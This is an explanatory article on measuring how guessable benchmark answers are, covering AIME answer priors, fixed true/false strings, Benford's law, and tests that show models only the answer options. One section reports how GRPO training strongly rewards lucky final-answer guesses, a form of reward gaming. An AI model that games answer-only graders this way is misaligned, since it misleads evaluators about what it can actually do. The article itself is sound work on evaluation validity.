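# Measuring how often benchmark answers can be guessed

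## What counts as guessing an answer

A benchmark is a set of questions used to measure and compare what AI models can do. Many benchmarks in mathematics and the sciences mark only the final answer. The grader, usually a short program or another language model, compares one number or formula with the answer on file and ignores any reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a derivation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a current example, ArXivMath, whose questions come from recent research papers. A language model marks the responses and accepts any expression mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. This kind of marking is cheap and compares answers reliably, since on earlier editions the judge agreed with the established label for 99.65% of responses.

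How much this matters depends on how often guesses succeed. A score of 5% means little on a benchmark where guessing without solving any problems gets 4%, but it means much more where the same guessing gets 0.1%.

### Right answers without sound solutions

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reach a correct final answer without a valid proof. They took competition problems with final answers, kept only the model responses that ended in the correct one, and had experienced olympiad competitors judge the reasoning. Three leading models had similar scores on final answers. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%; only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Disagreements between the judges imply an individual error rate of about 5%, too small to explain the result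 for o3.

Not all of that gap is guessing, so the share of answers with invalid proofs is a poor measure of the share of guesses. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in correct answers from a small model rewarded only for its final answers. The largest group, 34 of 131, was skipped checks, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the result, such as a wrong sign just before taking an absolute value. Few teachers would call either kind a guess. The word fits better for a further 21 that the paper calls miracle steps, where the right expression appears after a series of disconnected or invalid ones.

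Repeated attempts widen the gap between correct answers and sound solutions. Researchers often report pass@N, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in N attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the AIME 2024, an American school competition, the model that Mang and colleagues studied produced a sound solution to 26.7% of the problems. Counting final answers alone raised that figure by 31.2 percentage points.

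### The guess rate and its three parameters

Measuring guesses directly requires a definition. Take one item, meaning one question with its reference answer. A guesser G is any procedure, from a fixed answer to a trained model, that produces answers without solving the problem. Let I be the information G receives and B its effort budget: how long it may work, with how much computation, and how many answers it may submit. The guess rate of the item is then

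g(G, I, B) = the probability that the grader accepts an answer from G, given I and B.

Two natural summaries for a benchmark of n items are the mean rate, (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n, and the worst-item rate, which is the largest of the gᵢ. They can differ greatly. If 99 items each have a guess rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 90%, the mean rate is just under 1%, while the worst-item rate is 90%.

A question has a definite guess rate only once the guesser G, the information I and the budget B are specified. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) promises under a 1% chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work, but specifies no guesser or budget. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, come closer to a full specification. They asked mathematicians for research-level questions with "unguessable" answers, meaning roughly that a reader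 who may guess several times, without working out any details, has no realistic chance. This specifies the guesser (a reader), the information (the whole question) and part of the budget, but not the number of guesses. The number matters because twenty independent guesses, each with a 1% chance of being right, have about an 18% chance of including a correct answer. The organisers also concede that several of their questions had very few possible answers, which made them rather easy to guess.

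The information *I* comes in levels, which a problem from *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) illustrates. The problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and the answer is 8.

- **Format only.** The guesser knows that the answer is a whole number and nothing else. It can do no better than name a common one.
- **Options only.** It sees four choices, say 4, 8, 16 and 8π, without the question, and can pick the one that most resembles the others.
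- **Question read quickly.** It notices that the region is the same in all four quadrants and leans towards multiples of four.
- **Question with tools.** It scatters random points over the square from −2 to 2, finds that about half land inside the region, and rounds half of 16 to 8.

For questions with answer options, each level includes the information in the levels before it. A guesser can ignore the extra information, so the best achievable rate of correct guesses never falls from one level to the next. A particular guesser may still do worse with more information if a misleading detail draws it away from a good default.

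The number of answers allowed matters as much. Mang and colleagues gave their model the full question, allowed no written reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. On four benchmarks, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. For comparison, 64 different numbers picked at random from the AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. Both figures are success rates for 64 attempts rather than one, and the model's successes may not come from guessing at all.

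### Recall, shortcuts and conjectures

A model that was trained on a question and its answer may simply repeat the answer, and that success would not carry over to a new question of the same kind. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by comparing scores on the 2024 AIME, which had long been available online, with scores on the 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to correct for difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than expected after this correction, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. This gap points to recall, because the answer format was the same in both years and guessing from the format should have helped about equally in each.

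Telling recall from guessing on a single question is harder. Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributed significantly to their results of 33% to 73%, because the problems were too hard for the model to solve and had too many possible answers to guess. But their lists of the model's candidate answers make guessing more plausible than they suggest. One of the AIME problems asks how many integers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 675 and 506, which are a half, a third and a quarter of 2024 after rounding. Two fifths of 2024, rounded down, is 809, so a procedure that tried simple fractions of 2024 could have found the answer without having seen it.

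Using a valid shortcut does not count as guessing, even if the problem's author did not intend it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in the benchmark's hardest tier that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that removed much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) give a simpler example in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Asked whether two colours are enough to colour a graph so that no neighbours match, a model can immediately answer no if it spots a loop of odd length and knows the relevant theorem. They regard such shortcuts as invaluable in practice but a nuisance in a test of raw reasoning. The shortcut does affect what the test measures, but the model reaches its answer by applying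 a theorem, not by luck.

Conjectures are hard to classify because mathematicians often know what an answer must be, on good evidence, long before they can prove it. Models now sometimes label their own answers as guesses. Dekoninck and colleagues report that on ArXivMath's August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol explicitly presented all its incorrect answers as guesses. That label can cover anything from an arbitrary number to a formula that fits twenty computed cases. The finding also covers only incorrect answers, so it doesn't show how many of the correct ones were guesses.

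### Four procedures and two readings

Under a strict definition, an accepted answer is a guess unless the work behind it establishes the answer. A more lenient definition counts only answers that are right by luck, and excludes any that come from relevant reasoning about the problem's own data. One practical way to apply the lenient definition is to check whether the procedure still succeeds when the numbers in the problem change.

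| Procedure | Strict reading | Lenient reading | When the numbers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student always writes 12 | Guess | Guess | Fails, unless the answer stays 12 |
| A student assumes a figure is symmetric | Guess | Depends on the figure | Succeeds if the symmetry survives |
| A student computes small cases and extrapolates | Guess | Not a guess | Succeeds as far as the pattern holds |
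| A student derives the right formula from an unproved hypothesis | Guess | Not a guess | Succeeds as far as the hypothesis holds |

A student who assumes that a figure is symmetric can be right in two ways. For any given perimeter, the equilateral triangle has the largest area, so a student who assumes this without proof skips the hard step but is right every time. In other problems, the lengths just happen to make a triangle isosceles. A student who assumes two equal sides there is right by luck on any reading, because the assumption would be wrong for most other lengths.

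Extrapolating from small cases can also give a wrong answer. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31, and the doubling pattern also fails for every larger number of points. If a question concerns finitely many cases and a program checks them all, the computation involves no extrapolation and counts as a solution, even if it is inelegant.

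Graders differ on which correct answers deserve credit. ArXivMath's judge would credit all four students. A grading prompt in *Code2Math* (2026) gives zero to a correct answer "derived from fundamentally wrong logic (lucky guess)" and reserves full marks for complete reasoning. Under that rule, the student who writes 12 gets zero. The student with the unproved hypothesis is harder to grade, since the logic is sound and only a premise is unproved.

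Yao and colleagues change the numbers systematically, by replacing constants in competition problems with variables. The area problem above becomes one about ||x| − a| + ||y| − a| ≤ a, with answer 8a². They then test models on up to five versions of each problem. A loose score averages over the versions, and a strict score gives credit only when a model gets all of them right. On problems from the AMC, an easier American competition, the strict scores of six small models fell by an average of 47.9%. Slips also lower the strict score, so the fall doesn't measure guessing alone. A model that solves each version without guessing 80% of the time, with independent slips, gets all five right only 33% of the time. On the loose score, where a slip loses credit for only one version, the same six models lost about 15% on average. The losses ranged from 2.6% to 38.5%, so the test still separates models.

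The test also misses some guesses, because some answers stay the same when the numbers change. The templates of Yao and colleagues explicitly allow for constant answers, which are common in physics. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) notes that materials with quite different microscopic details often share the same topological number, and it uses systems and quantities chosen with that in mind, to make guessing harder. Someone who always gives the usual value would pass the test on a question with a constant answer without solving it.

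### What a failed guesser proves

A researcher can prove that items are guessable by fixing a guesser before looking at the answers, running it, and finding that it succeeds often. The guesser has to be fixed first because, for any question, there is some procedure that prints its answer. For example, a student who always writes 12 has a guess rate of 100% on every item whose answer is 12. A single correct guess is also too little evidence, since the researcher needs enough attempts to put a confidence bound on the rate.

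A guesser's failure proves much less than a success. An item's guessability is the highest guess rate that someone without the answer could achieve with a given level of information and effort. Each guesser's guess rate is a lower bound on guessability. If a guesser scores zero, the bound is zero, and one new idea may be enough to produce a better guesser.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had checked such datasets by training a model on the second sentence alone, and considered the dataset flawed if the model did well. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with a flaw that this check could not detect. They copied each pair three times, once for each possible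 answer, and replaced the first sentence with the answer. A model that sees only the second sentence can then get no more than a third of the answers right, even though reading the first sentence is enough to get them all right.

Real data had a milder form of the same fault. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding one word that looks useless to a human reader, the last noun of the first sentence, raised the score to 74.6%. This means the new model solved 15% of the items that the first model got wrong, so it would have been a mistake to certify all of those items as unguessable after the first test.

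A successful guesser is also limited as evidence, because it shows how the answers could be reached but not how a given model reached them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on SNLI and a related dataset by editing the context of items so that a guesser without access to it would fail. Models that saw the full input still got most of the edited items right.

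## Guessing from the distribution of answers alone

A guesser that never sees the questions can beat the nominal chance rate, which is the hit rate if every allowed answer were equally likely, as long as some answers are more common than others. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) accepts whole numbers from 0 to 999, so its nominal chance rate is 0.1%. Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a wiki page for competition students, calls guessing under this format "almost futile". That is about right for a single guess, even though past answers are uneven enough to double or triple the rate, but it is not true for dozens of guesses per question.

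### Three rates from one distribution

Let p(a) be the share of a benchmark's questions whose correct answer is a. The answer prior is this distribution of correct answers before anyone reads a question. Three simple guessers use it in different ways.

- **Constant guess.** The guesser gives the same answer a every time and is right on a share p(a) of the questions. Its best choice is the most common answer, which scores max p(a).
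- **Random draw.** The guesser picks each answer with the probability that the prior gives it. The guess and the correct answer are both a with probability p(a) × p(a), so the total rate is Σ p(a)².
- **Several guesses.** The guesser submits m different answers to each question. Only one answer can be correct, so the chances add up, and the best rate is the sum of the m largest values of p(a).

A random draw can't beat the best constant guess. Suppose a guesser ignores the question and gives answer a with probability q(a). Its hit rate is Σ q(a)p(a), a weighted average of the values of p, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the guesser picks evenly among K allowed answers, its hit rate is 1/K, the nominal chance rate, whatever the prior p is, but a guesser that knows the prior can usually do better.

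For example, suppose that half of a benchmark's answers fall evenly on the numbers 0 to 99 and the other half evenly on 100 to 999. Each low number is then the answer to 0.5% of the questions and each high number to about 0.056%. Any low number makes a constant guess worth 0.5%, five times the nominal 0.1%. A random draw scores

100 × 0.005² + 900 × 0.00056² ≈ 0.28%.

Guessing ten different numbers from the hundred low ones would include the correct answer 5% of the time, compared with a nominal 1%, and guessing all hundred would include it 50% of the time, compared with a nominal 10%.

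### How uneven AIME answers are

The real AIME prior has a similar shape. The counts in the table were made for this reference from a public archive of past papers. They cover 238 answers from 1983 to early 2002, with some problems missing and a gap from late 1997 to late 1999. The last column covers 38 more recent answers. Fifteen are all the answers in Art of Problem Solving's *2023 AIME I Answer Key*. The others are the first five or six answers in each of Areteem's keys for the 2024 AIME I (*2024 AIME I Answer Key Released*, 2024), 2025 AIME I, 2025 AIME II and 2026 AIME I.

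| Answer | Count, 1983–2002 | Share | Count, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 67 | 28.2% | 13 |
| 100–199 | 42 | 17.6% | 8 |
| 200–299 | 14 | 5.9% | 6 |
| 300–399 | 25 | 10.5% | 2 |
| 400–499 | 20 | 8.4% | 1 |
| 500–599 | 13 | 5.5% | 2 |
| 600–699 | 10 | 4.2% | 2 |
| 700–799 | 17 | 7.1% | 1 |
| 800–899 | 14 | 5.9% | 2 |
| 900–999 | 16 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Total | 238 | 100% | 38 |

Numbers below 100 make up 28% of the older answers and 34% of the recent ones, while an even spread would give 10%. The recent sample leans towards easy problems, since 29 of its 38 answers come from the first six problems on a paper. This probably matters little, because in the older papers 30% of the answers to the first six problems were below 100, compared with 27% of the answers to later problems.

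Part of the skew comes from the way AIME problems turn fractions into whole numbers. Many ask for a probability or a length as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and then for m + n. In a 1983 problem, three of 25 knights seated at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that at least two of them were sitting next to each other. The probability is 11/46, so the answer is 57. Simple fractions have small numerators and denominators, so their sums are small too. Of the 238 older problems, 37 ask for a sum of this kind, and 19 of those answers (51%) are below 100.

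Of the other 201 problems, 48 (24%) have answers below 100, which is still more than twice the share an even spread would give. Many of these 48 ask for a quantity that is naturally small, such as the hypotenuse of a triangle (26) or the number of players in a tournament (25). Problems that ask for the last three digits of a huge number reduce the skew, because those digits can take almost any value.

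If answers fall evenly within the lowest band, any constant guess below 100 would be right about 0.28% of the time. The instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems* set no penalty for wrong answers, so an examinee loses nothing by trying it. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, a version of the exam for testing AI models, has 30 problems, and a constant guess would get 0.08 of them right on average. A gain that small can't affect comparisons between the best models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports near-perfect accuracy for them on its own now-archived AIME benchmark.

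The prior matters when a guesser gets many attempts per problem. A guesser that submits 64 different numbers from the whole range would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. Choosing all 64 from the numbers below 100 raises this to about 18% (0.64 × 28%). The 64-answer lists that Mang and colleagues collected still did better than 18%, but by a smaller factor than a comparison with 6.4% suggests.

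### Picking the guess on one set of answers and scoring it on another

The most common answer among the 238 is 840, which appears five times. The five problems are unrelated; one is about the number of fish in a lake, another about the number of line segments inside a polyhedron. The most common answer in a list always scores well on that list, even if it is common only by chance, so 5/238, or 2.1%, is not a reliable estimate of the guess rate for "always answer 840".

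To see how large this effect can be, suppose that 930 answers, roughly the size of the full archive, were drawn uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999. Each number would appear 0.93 times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, a given number has a 0.27% chance of appearing five or more times, so on average two or three of the thousand numbers would do so. The most common number would usually appear five or six times. Its apparent guess rate would be 0.5% to 0.6%, although the true rate for every number is 0.1%.

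The remedy is to choose the guess using answers from earlier years and score it on later ones. Among the 100 answers from 1983 to 1991, the numbers 20, 61 and 840 tie for most common with three appearances each, so guessing any one of them would appear to succeed 3% of the time. Among the 138 answers from 1992 to 2002, 20 never appears, 61 appears once and 840 appears twice. None of the three appears among the 38 recent answers. Picking one of the three at random would therefore give an expected one correct answer in 176 questions, or 0.6%.

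That is a fifth of the apparent rate, though it is based on just three appearances. Two of them are of 840, which may really be a popular answer, since it has more divisors than any smaller number and counting problems often end in a product of small factors. The sample is too small to settle this, because even a constant guess with a true rate of 1% would miss all 176 questions about 17% of the time.

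The random draw has the same problem. Squaring and adding the observed shares of the 238 answers gives 0.65%, but most of that comes from matching each answer with itself. A fairer estimate counts only pairs of different problems. Of the 238 × 237 / 2 = 28,203 pairs, 66 have the same answer, which gives 0.23%.

### One true/false string for every question

Constant guesses do much better where the format allows fewer answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, scored AI models on Vietnam's high school graduation exams with the official marking rules. One part of these exams gives four statements per question and asks whether each is true or false. A question earns 0.10 points for one correct answer, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1 for all four. In ten of the eleven subjects, four such questions are worth 4 of the exam's 10 points.

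Since this format gives partial credit, the natural measure is the expected number of points and not the chance of a hit. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has 16 equally likely outcomes per question. One has no statement right, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. The expected score is

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1) / 16 = 0.306 points.

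Over four questions that makes 1.225 points, or 12.25% of the whole exam.

A constant guess here is a fixed string of four answers, the same for every question. Nguyen and colleagues had the answer keys for 20 exams. For each exam, they chose the string that scored best on the other 19 and tested it on that exam. The best string was always true, true, false, false. It earned between 11.07% and 24.25% of an exam's points and beat coin-flipping on 18 of the 20 exams. It matches the key exactly on 14.5% of questions, compared with the 6.25% expected if all 16 possible strings were equally common.

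The 12.25% for coin-flipping is the right comparison for the string. The paper also gives random baselines of 19.75% to 27.25% for whole exams, but these include points from guessing on multiple-choice questions, which the string doesn't answer. The string would look useless if compared with those baselines.

Choosing the string on other exams assumes that answer keys in different subjects and years share a pattern, which is only partly true. In mathematics, the first statement was true in all 96 questions with available keys, but in geography in 2026 it was true in only 29%. A separate string for each subject might do better, but the patterns also change over time. In mathematics, the second statement was true in 19% of questions in one year and 75% in the other.

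The paper also gives an example of a string chosen on the same exam it is scored on. On the 2026 economics and law exam, the best of the 16 possible strings earns 1.75 points, well above the coin-flipping average of 1.225. The best string would beat that average on almost any exam. On any question, one of the 16 strings gets all four statements right, four get three right, and so on, in the same proportions as coin flips. The 16 strings therefore always average 1.225 points, and the best of them earns more unless all 16 tie.

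The fixed string's score matters more for weak models than for strong ones. It works out at 0.28 to 0.61 points per question. The weakest of the eight models averaged 0.597, which the string could match on a favourable exam, while the strongest averaged 0.949. On the 2026 biology exam, however, the string beat even a good model, Qwen3.5-27B. Both judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly, but the string got two questions completely right and earned 2.35 points, while the model made errors on all four questions and earned 1.75.

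### Leading digits in a physics test bank

A skewed prior may not help at all when a question lists its answer options. *Benford's Law* (Slepkov, Ironside and DiBattista, 2015; first released in 2013), a study of physics questions, shows why. It starts from Benford's law, a pattern in many real-world numbers in which the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. Slepkov and colleagues recorded the first digits of numerical answers in two physics textbooks and a chemistry textbook, and all three fit the law well.

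They then asked whether a student who knew no physics could use this on a multiple-choice test. The strategy is to choose the option with the lowest first digit and break ties at random. If correct answers follow Benford's law and the wrong options have evenly distributed first digits, the strategy should work well. Hoppe (2013), in *Benford's Law and Distractors in Multiple Choice Exams*, derived the exact success rate for a question with N wrong options:

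P = Σ bᵢ [(10 − i)^(N+1) − (9 − i)^(N+1)] / [9^N (N + 1)],

where i runs from 1 to 9 and bᵢ is the Benford probability of the digit i. Each term covers the case where the correct answer starts with i. The student then succeeds if every wrong option starts with a higher digit, and has an equal share of the chance if some tie. The formula gives 53% for three options, 44% for four and 38% for five. Blind guessing gives 33%, 25% and 20%.

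Slepkov and colleagues tried the strategy on the question bank that accompanies one of the physics textbooks, and it scored 24.6%. They report that most of the questions had four options, so this was no better than chance. The correct answers followed Benford's law, but so did the wrong options. The first digit was 1 in 27.7% of the 1,485 correct answers and 29.1% of the 5,671 wrong ones.

Bayes' rule explains the failure. Let p(x) be the probability that a correct answer has first digit x, and r(x) the same probability for a wrong option. If the options are independent and appear in random order, the chance that an option with first digit x is correct is proportional to p(x)/r(x). When p and r are the same, this ratio is 1 for every option, so the first digits don't help a guesser, however skewed their distribution is. Differences between right and wrong options do help, and researchers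 look for them by showing a model only the options.

The result is in some doubt because the paper's numbers give 3.8 wrong options for each correct answer, which fits a bank of mostly five-option questions better than one of mostly four-option questions. If most questions did have five options, chance would be nearer 21% and the strategy would have gained a few points over chance.

Benford's law helps even less when a question has no answer options. A student who guesses that the answer starts with 1 still has to get the remaining digits and the power of ten right.

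### Answer types in a training set

Common answers matter in training as well as in testing. Developers often train models on MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems with free-form answers. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,399 of its training problems by the form of the answer and gave each form a guess rate.

| Type of answer | Share of problems | Stated guess rate |
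|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| Short list of values | 0.62% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |
| All other types | 44.05% | 0% |

The rates assume that every answer of a given type is equally likely. For example, there are 21 integers from −10 to 10, so the rate for that type is 1/21, or 4.76%. The rates also assume that the guesser knows the type of each answer in advance. Such a guesser would score an average of 1.48% over the whole set.

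Real answers are less evenly distributed. Wang and colleagues also report that always guessing "2" is correct on 2.69% of all the problems, nearly twice the 1.48%. That is about 199 problems. Among problems with a small-integer answer, guessing "2" is right 11% of the time, more than double the stated 4.76%. Wang and colleagues found "2" on the same data they scored it on, but with 199 appearances, luck accounts for little of the result.

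Two other figures in the paper need correcting. It gives 20.6% as the score from sampling evenly among the ten most common answers, but none of the ten is correct more than 2.69% of the time. The 20.6% is the rate for submitting all ten, and one draw from them would score about 2.1%. The paper's 1% rate for simple fractions assumes about 100 fractions in lowest terms with numerator and denominator at most 20 in absolute value. There are 470, excluding whole numbers, so an even guess would succeed 0.2% of the time.

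### Lucky answers in reinforcement learning

The paper focuses mainly on how these guesses affect training. In reinforcement learning on problems like these, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a reward of +1 or −1, subtracts the average reward for that problem, and divides by the standard deviation. If c attempts are correct and w are wrong, each correct attempt gets a weight of √(w/c).

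Rare successes therefore get the most weight. If only one of 16 attempts is correct, it gets a weight of √15, about 3.9, whereas if eight are correct, each gets a weight of 1. This makes sense if the rare success is a real solution to a hard problem, but if it is a lucky guess, training most strongly reinforces an attempt that contained no useful reasoning.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all and guesses evenly among the integers from −10 to 10, with the correct answer in that range. The chance of at least one hit in 16 attempts is 1 − (20/21)¹⁶, or 54%. At the 0.28% rate for AIME answers below 100, the chance would be about 4%. These hits cause trouble only when the guesses vary. If the model wrote "2" in every attempt, all 16 rewards would be equal and wouldn't push it in either direction.

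The share of reward that goes to guesses depends on how often the model solves the problem. Suppose it solves the problem with probability s and, when it doesn't, guesses correctly with probability g. Real solutions then make up s / (s + (1 − s)g) of its correct answers. With g at 4.76%, that is 53% for a model that solves the problem 5% of the time and over 99% for one that solves it 90% of the time, so guessing is mainly a problem early in training or with weak models. Easy problems are also more exposed to guessing, since 69.2% of the problems at MATH's lowest difficulty level have one of the guessable answer types, compared with 45.9% at the highest.

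To reduce the effect, Wang and colleagues gave every correct attempt the same weight, however rare it was, and scaled the weights of the wrong attempts to balance. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% with ordinary GRPO. The gains were largest on some of the benchmarks with few possible answers, which fits the explanation. On SAT-Math, which is multiple-choice, the score rose from 65.6% to 71.9%.

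This is weak evidence that lucky guesses were to blame. All the SAT-Math scores in the paper are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the gain was only four questions. An existing variant of GRPO that keeps the same weighting of rare successes averaged 36.3%, almost as much as the new method. The researchers also used the average score on the same eight benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to report. With a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO shrank to one percentage point.

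## Withholding the question and showing only the options

The options of a multiple-choice question can reveal its answer. If question writers tend to make correct options longer, more precise or different in kind from the wrong ones, a guesser can pick them out without seeing the question. A question-withheld test measures how often this works by giving a model only the options.

### Running the test

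1. **Remove the question.** The model sees only the options. For a reading or image test, a researcher can instead remove the passage or picture and leave the question, which gives the model more to go on.
2. **Shuffle the options.** Each option gets a random letter.
3. **Require an answer.** The prompt tells the model to choose a letter even though the question is missing.
4. **Compare the accuracy with two baselines.** One is the nominal chance rate, such as 25% for four options. The other is the majority-position baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct.

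Shuffling matters because both answer keys and models can favour certain letters. If C is correct on 30% of the questions and the model tends to choose C, it can score above 25% regardless of what the options contain. After a random shuffle, every letter is equally likely to be correct, so choosing one letter more often doesn't raise the expected score. The majority-position baseline is then only slightly above the nominal chance rate. With 1,000 four-option questions, the most common letter will be correct about 26.6% of the time by luck alone.

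Averaging over several option orders is safer than relying on one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares two corrections for the effects of option order. One adjusts for how much the model favours each letter, while the other combines the probabilities from asking each question with the options in the given order and in reverse. Both roughly halve the variation in accuracy between positions of the correct answer. However, the letter adjustment fixes almost none of the questions on which reordering changes the model's answer, while asking in both orders fixes about a third.

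Models often decline to answer when the question is missing, so the wording of the prompt affects the score. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, told models to use any strategy necessary. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 48.4% on ARC, a school science test, with this prompt and 41.3% with a standard one. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to refusals, which score zero, whereas a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

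### From sentence pairs to answer options

The method comes from research on language inference, where a model must say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues trained models on the second sentence alone and found that these "hypothesis-only" baselines did better on several datasets than always choosing the most common answer. In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models without training them further. Some answers score well just because they contain common words, so they compared the probability a model assigned to an answer with and without the question.

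In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether four open language models could answer from the options alone. They used three benchmarks: ARC, the exam collection MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Each prompt included 5 to 25 examples that showed the options and the correct letter but no question. The models beat the majority baseline, which always picks the most common correct letter, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

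People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which is an obvious weakness. T5, a small model trained on the options alone, reached 72.1%, so the two kinds of ending must differ in ways that are easy to learn. On ARC, T5 did no better than the majority baseline. The researchers conclude that larger models succeed on ARC because of knowledge from their general training. This is plausible, but T5 also had much less chance to learn any patterns in ARC, which has about 1,100 training questions compared with about 40,000 for HellaSwag.

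In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 more recent models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when models saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options. Giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort did little to raise its options-only score.

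### Checking for memorised answers

A model that trained on the test questions might recognise the options and remember which was correct. *Artifacts or Abduction* checks for this with three prompts that include the question. One repeats the correct answer under all four letters, another leaves the four options blank, and the third omits them. These prompts give no way to tell the options apart, so only a model that remembers the correct letter can do well. Just one of the resulting scores beat the majority baseline, by a very small margin.

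This control detects whether a model remembers the letter of the correct option, but not whether it remembers the text. A model that remembered only the text would fail all three prompts but could still choose correctly when shown the options. Shuffling the options already prevents a model from using remembered letters, so memory of the text is the more serious concern. A stronger control would use questions written after the model's training data ended.

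*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against memorisation. The researchers searched the web for questions from 12 benchmarks and found 45% of the MMLU questions they sampled, but almost none from HellaSwag. Yet models solved 84% of the HellaSwag questions from the options alone, compared with 49% for MMLU. The search misses some copies, but if memory were the main explanation, models would probably have scored higher on MMLU.

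### Flawed options or skilled guessing?

Researchers disagree about what a high options-only score means. Many take it as proof that the options are flawed, and some questions clearly fit that view. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the 2025 study replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model switched to the glass bottle.

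Others argue that a model may work out the missing question and then answer it from knowledge. *BenchMarker* gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The second approach uses the knowledge the question was meant to test.

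The 2025 study looked for this in the models' written reasoning. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly, but only 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. Reconstructing the question could lead models to the right answer, but they could also choose an answer first and then make up a question to justify it. For example, a model that picks the can because it is a drink may then make up a question about recycling to fit that choice. A model that picks a wrong option would make up a question with a different answer, which could hardly match the original.

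A better test, which Balepur and colleagues used in the 2024 study, has the model invent a question from the options and then answer it. Replacing the invented question with a random one lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions did help. The researchers also examined 100 questions that LLaMA-2 invented for ARC items. A person with access to Google answered each one, and the researchers checked the answer against the original item.

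| Invented question | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original | 28 | 100% |
| Differs, but an option answers it | 57 | 29.3% |
| No option answers it | 15 | 0% |

Overall accuracy averages 44.7%, well above the 25% expected by chance. Accuracy averages only 23% on the 72 questions that don't match the original, so recovering the original question accounts for the whole advantage in this sample. However, this doesn't show that models also recover the question when they answer directly from the options. The two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement).

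### Counting the shortcuts

*BenchMarker* tries to determine, on a large scale, whether models answer correctly because the options are flawed or because they infer the missing question. It asks GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options by any strategy and then guess the question, and it takes the majority result. Another model judges whether the guessed question matches the original. Two questions also match if knowing the answer to one would probably be enough to answer the other. An item has a "shortcut" if the models answer it correctly but their guessed question doesn't match. With GPT-5 as the judge, these labels agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

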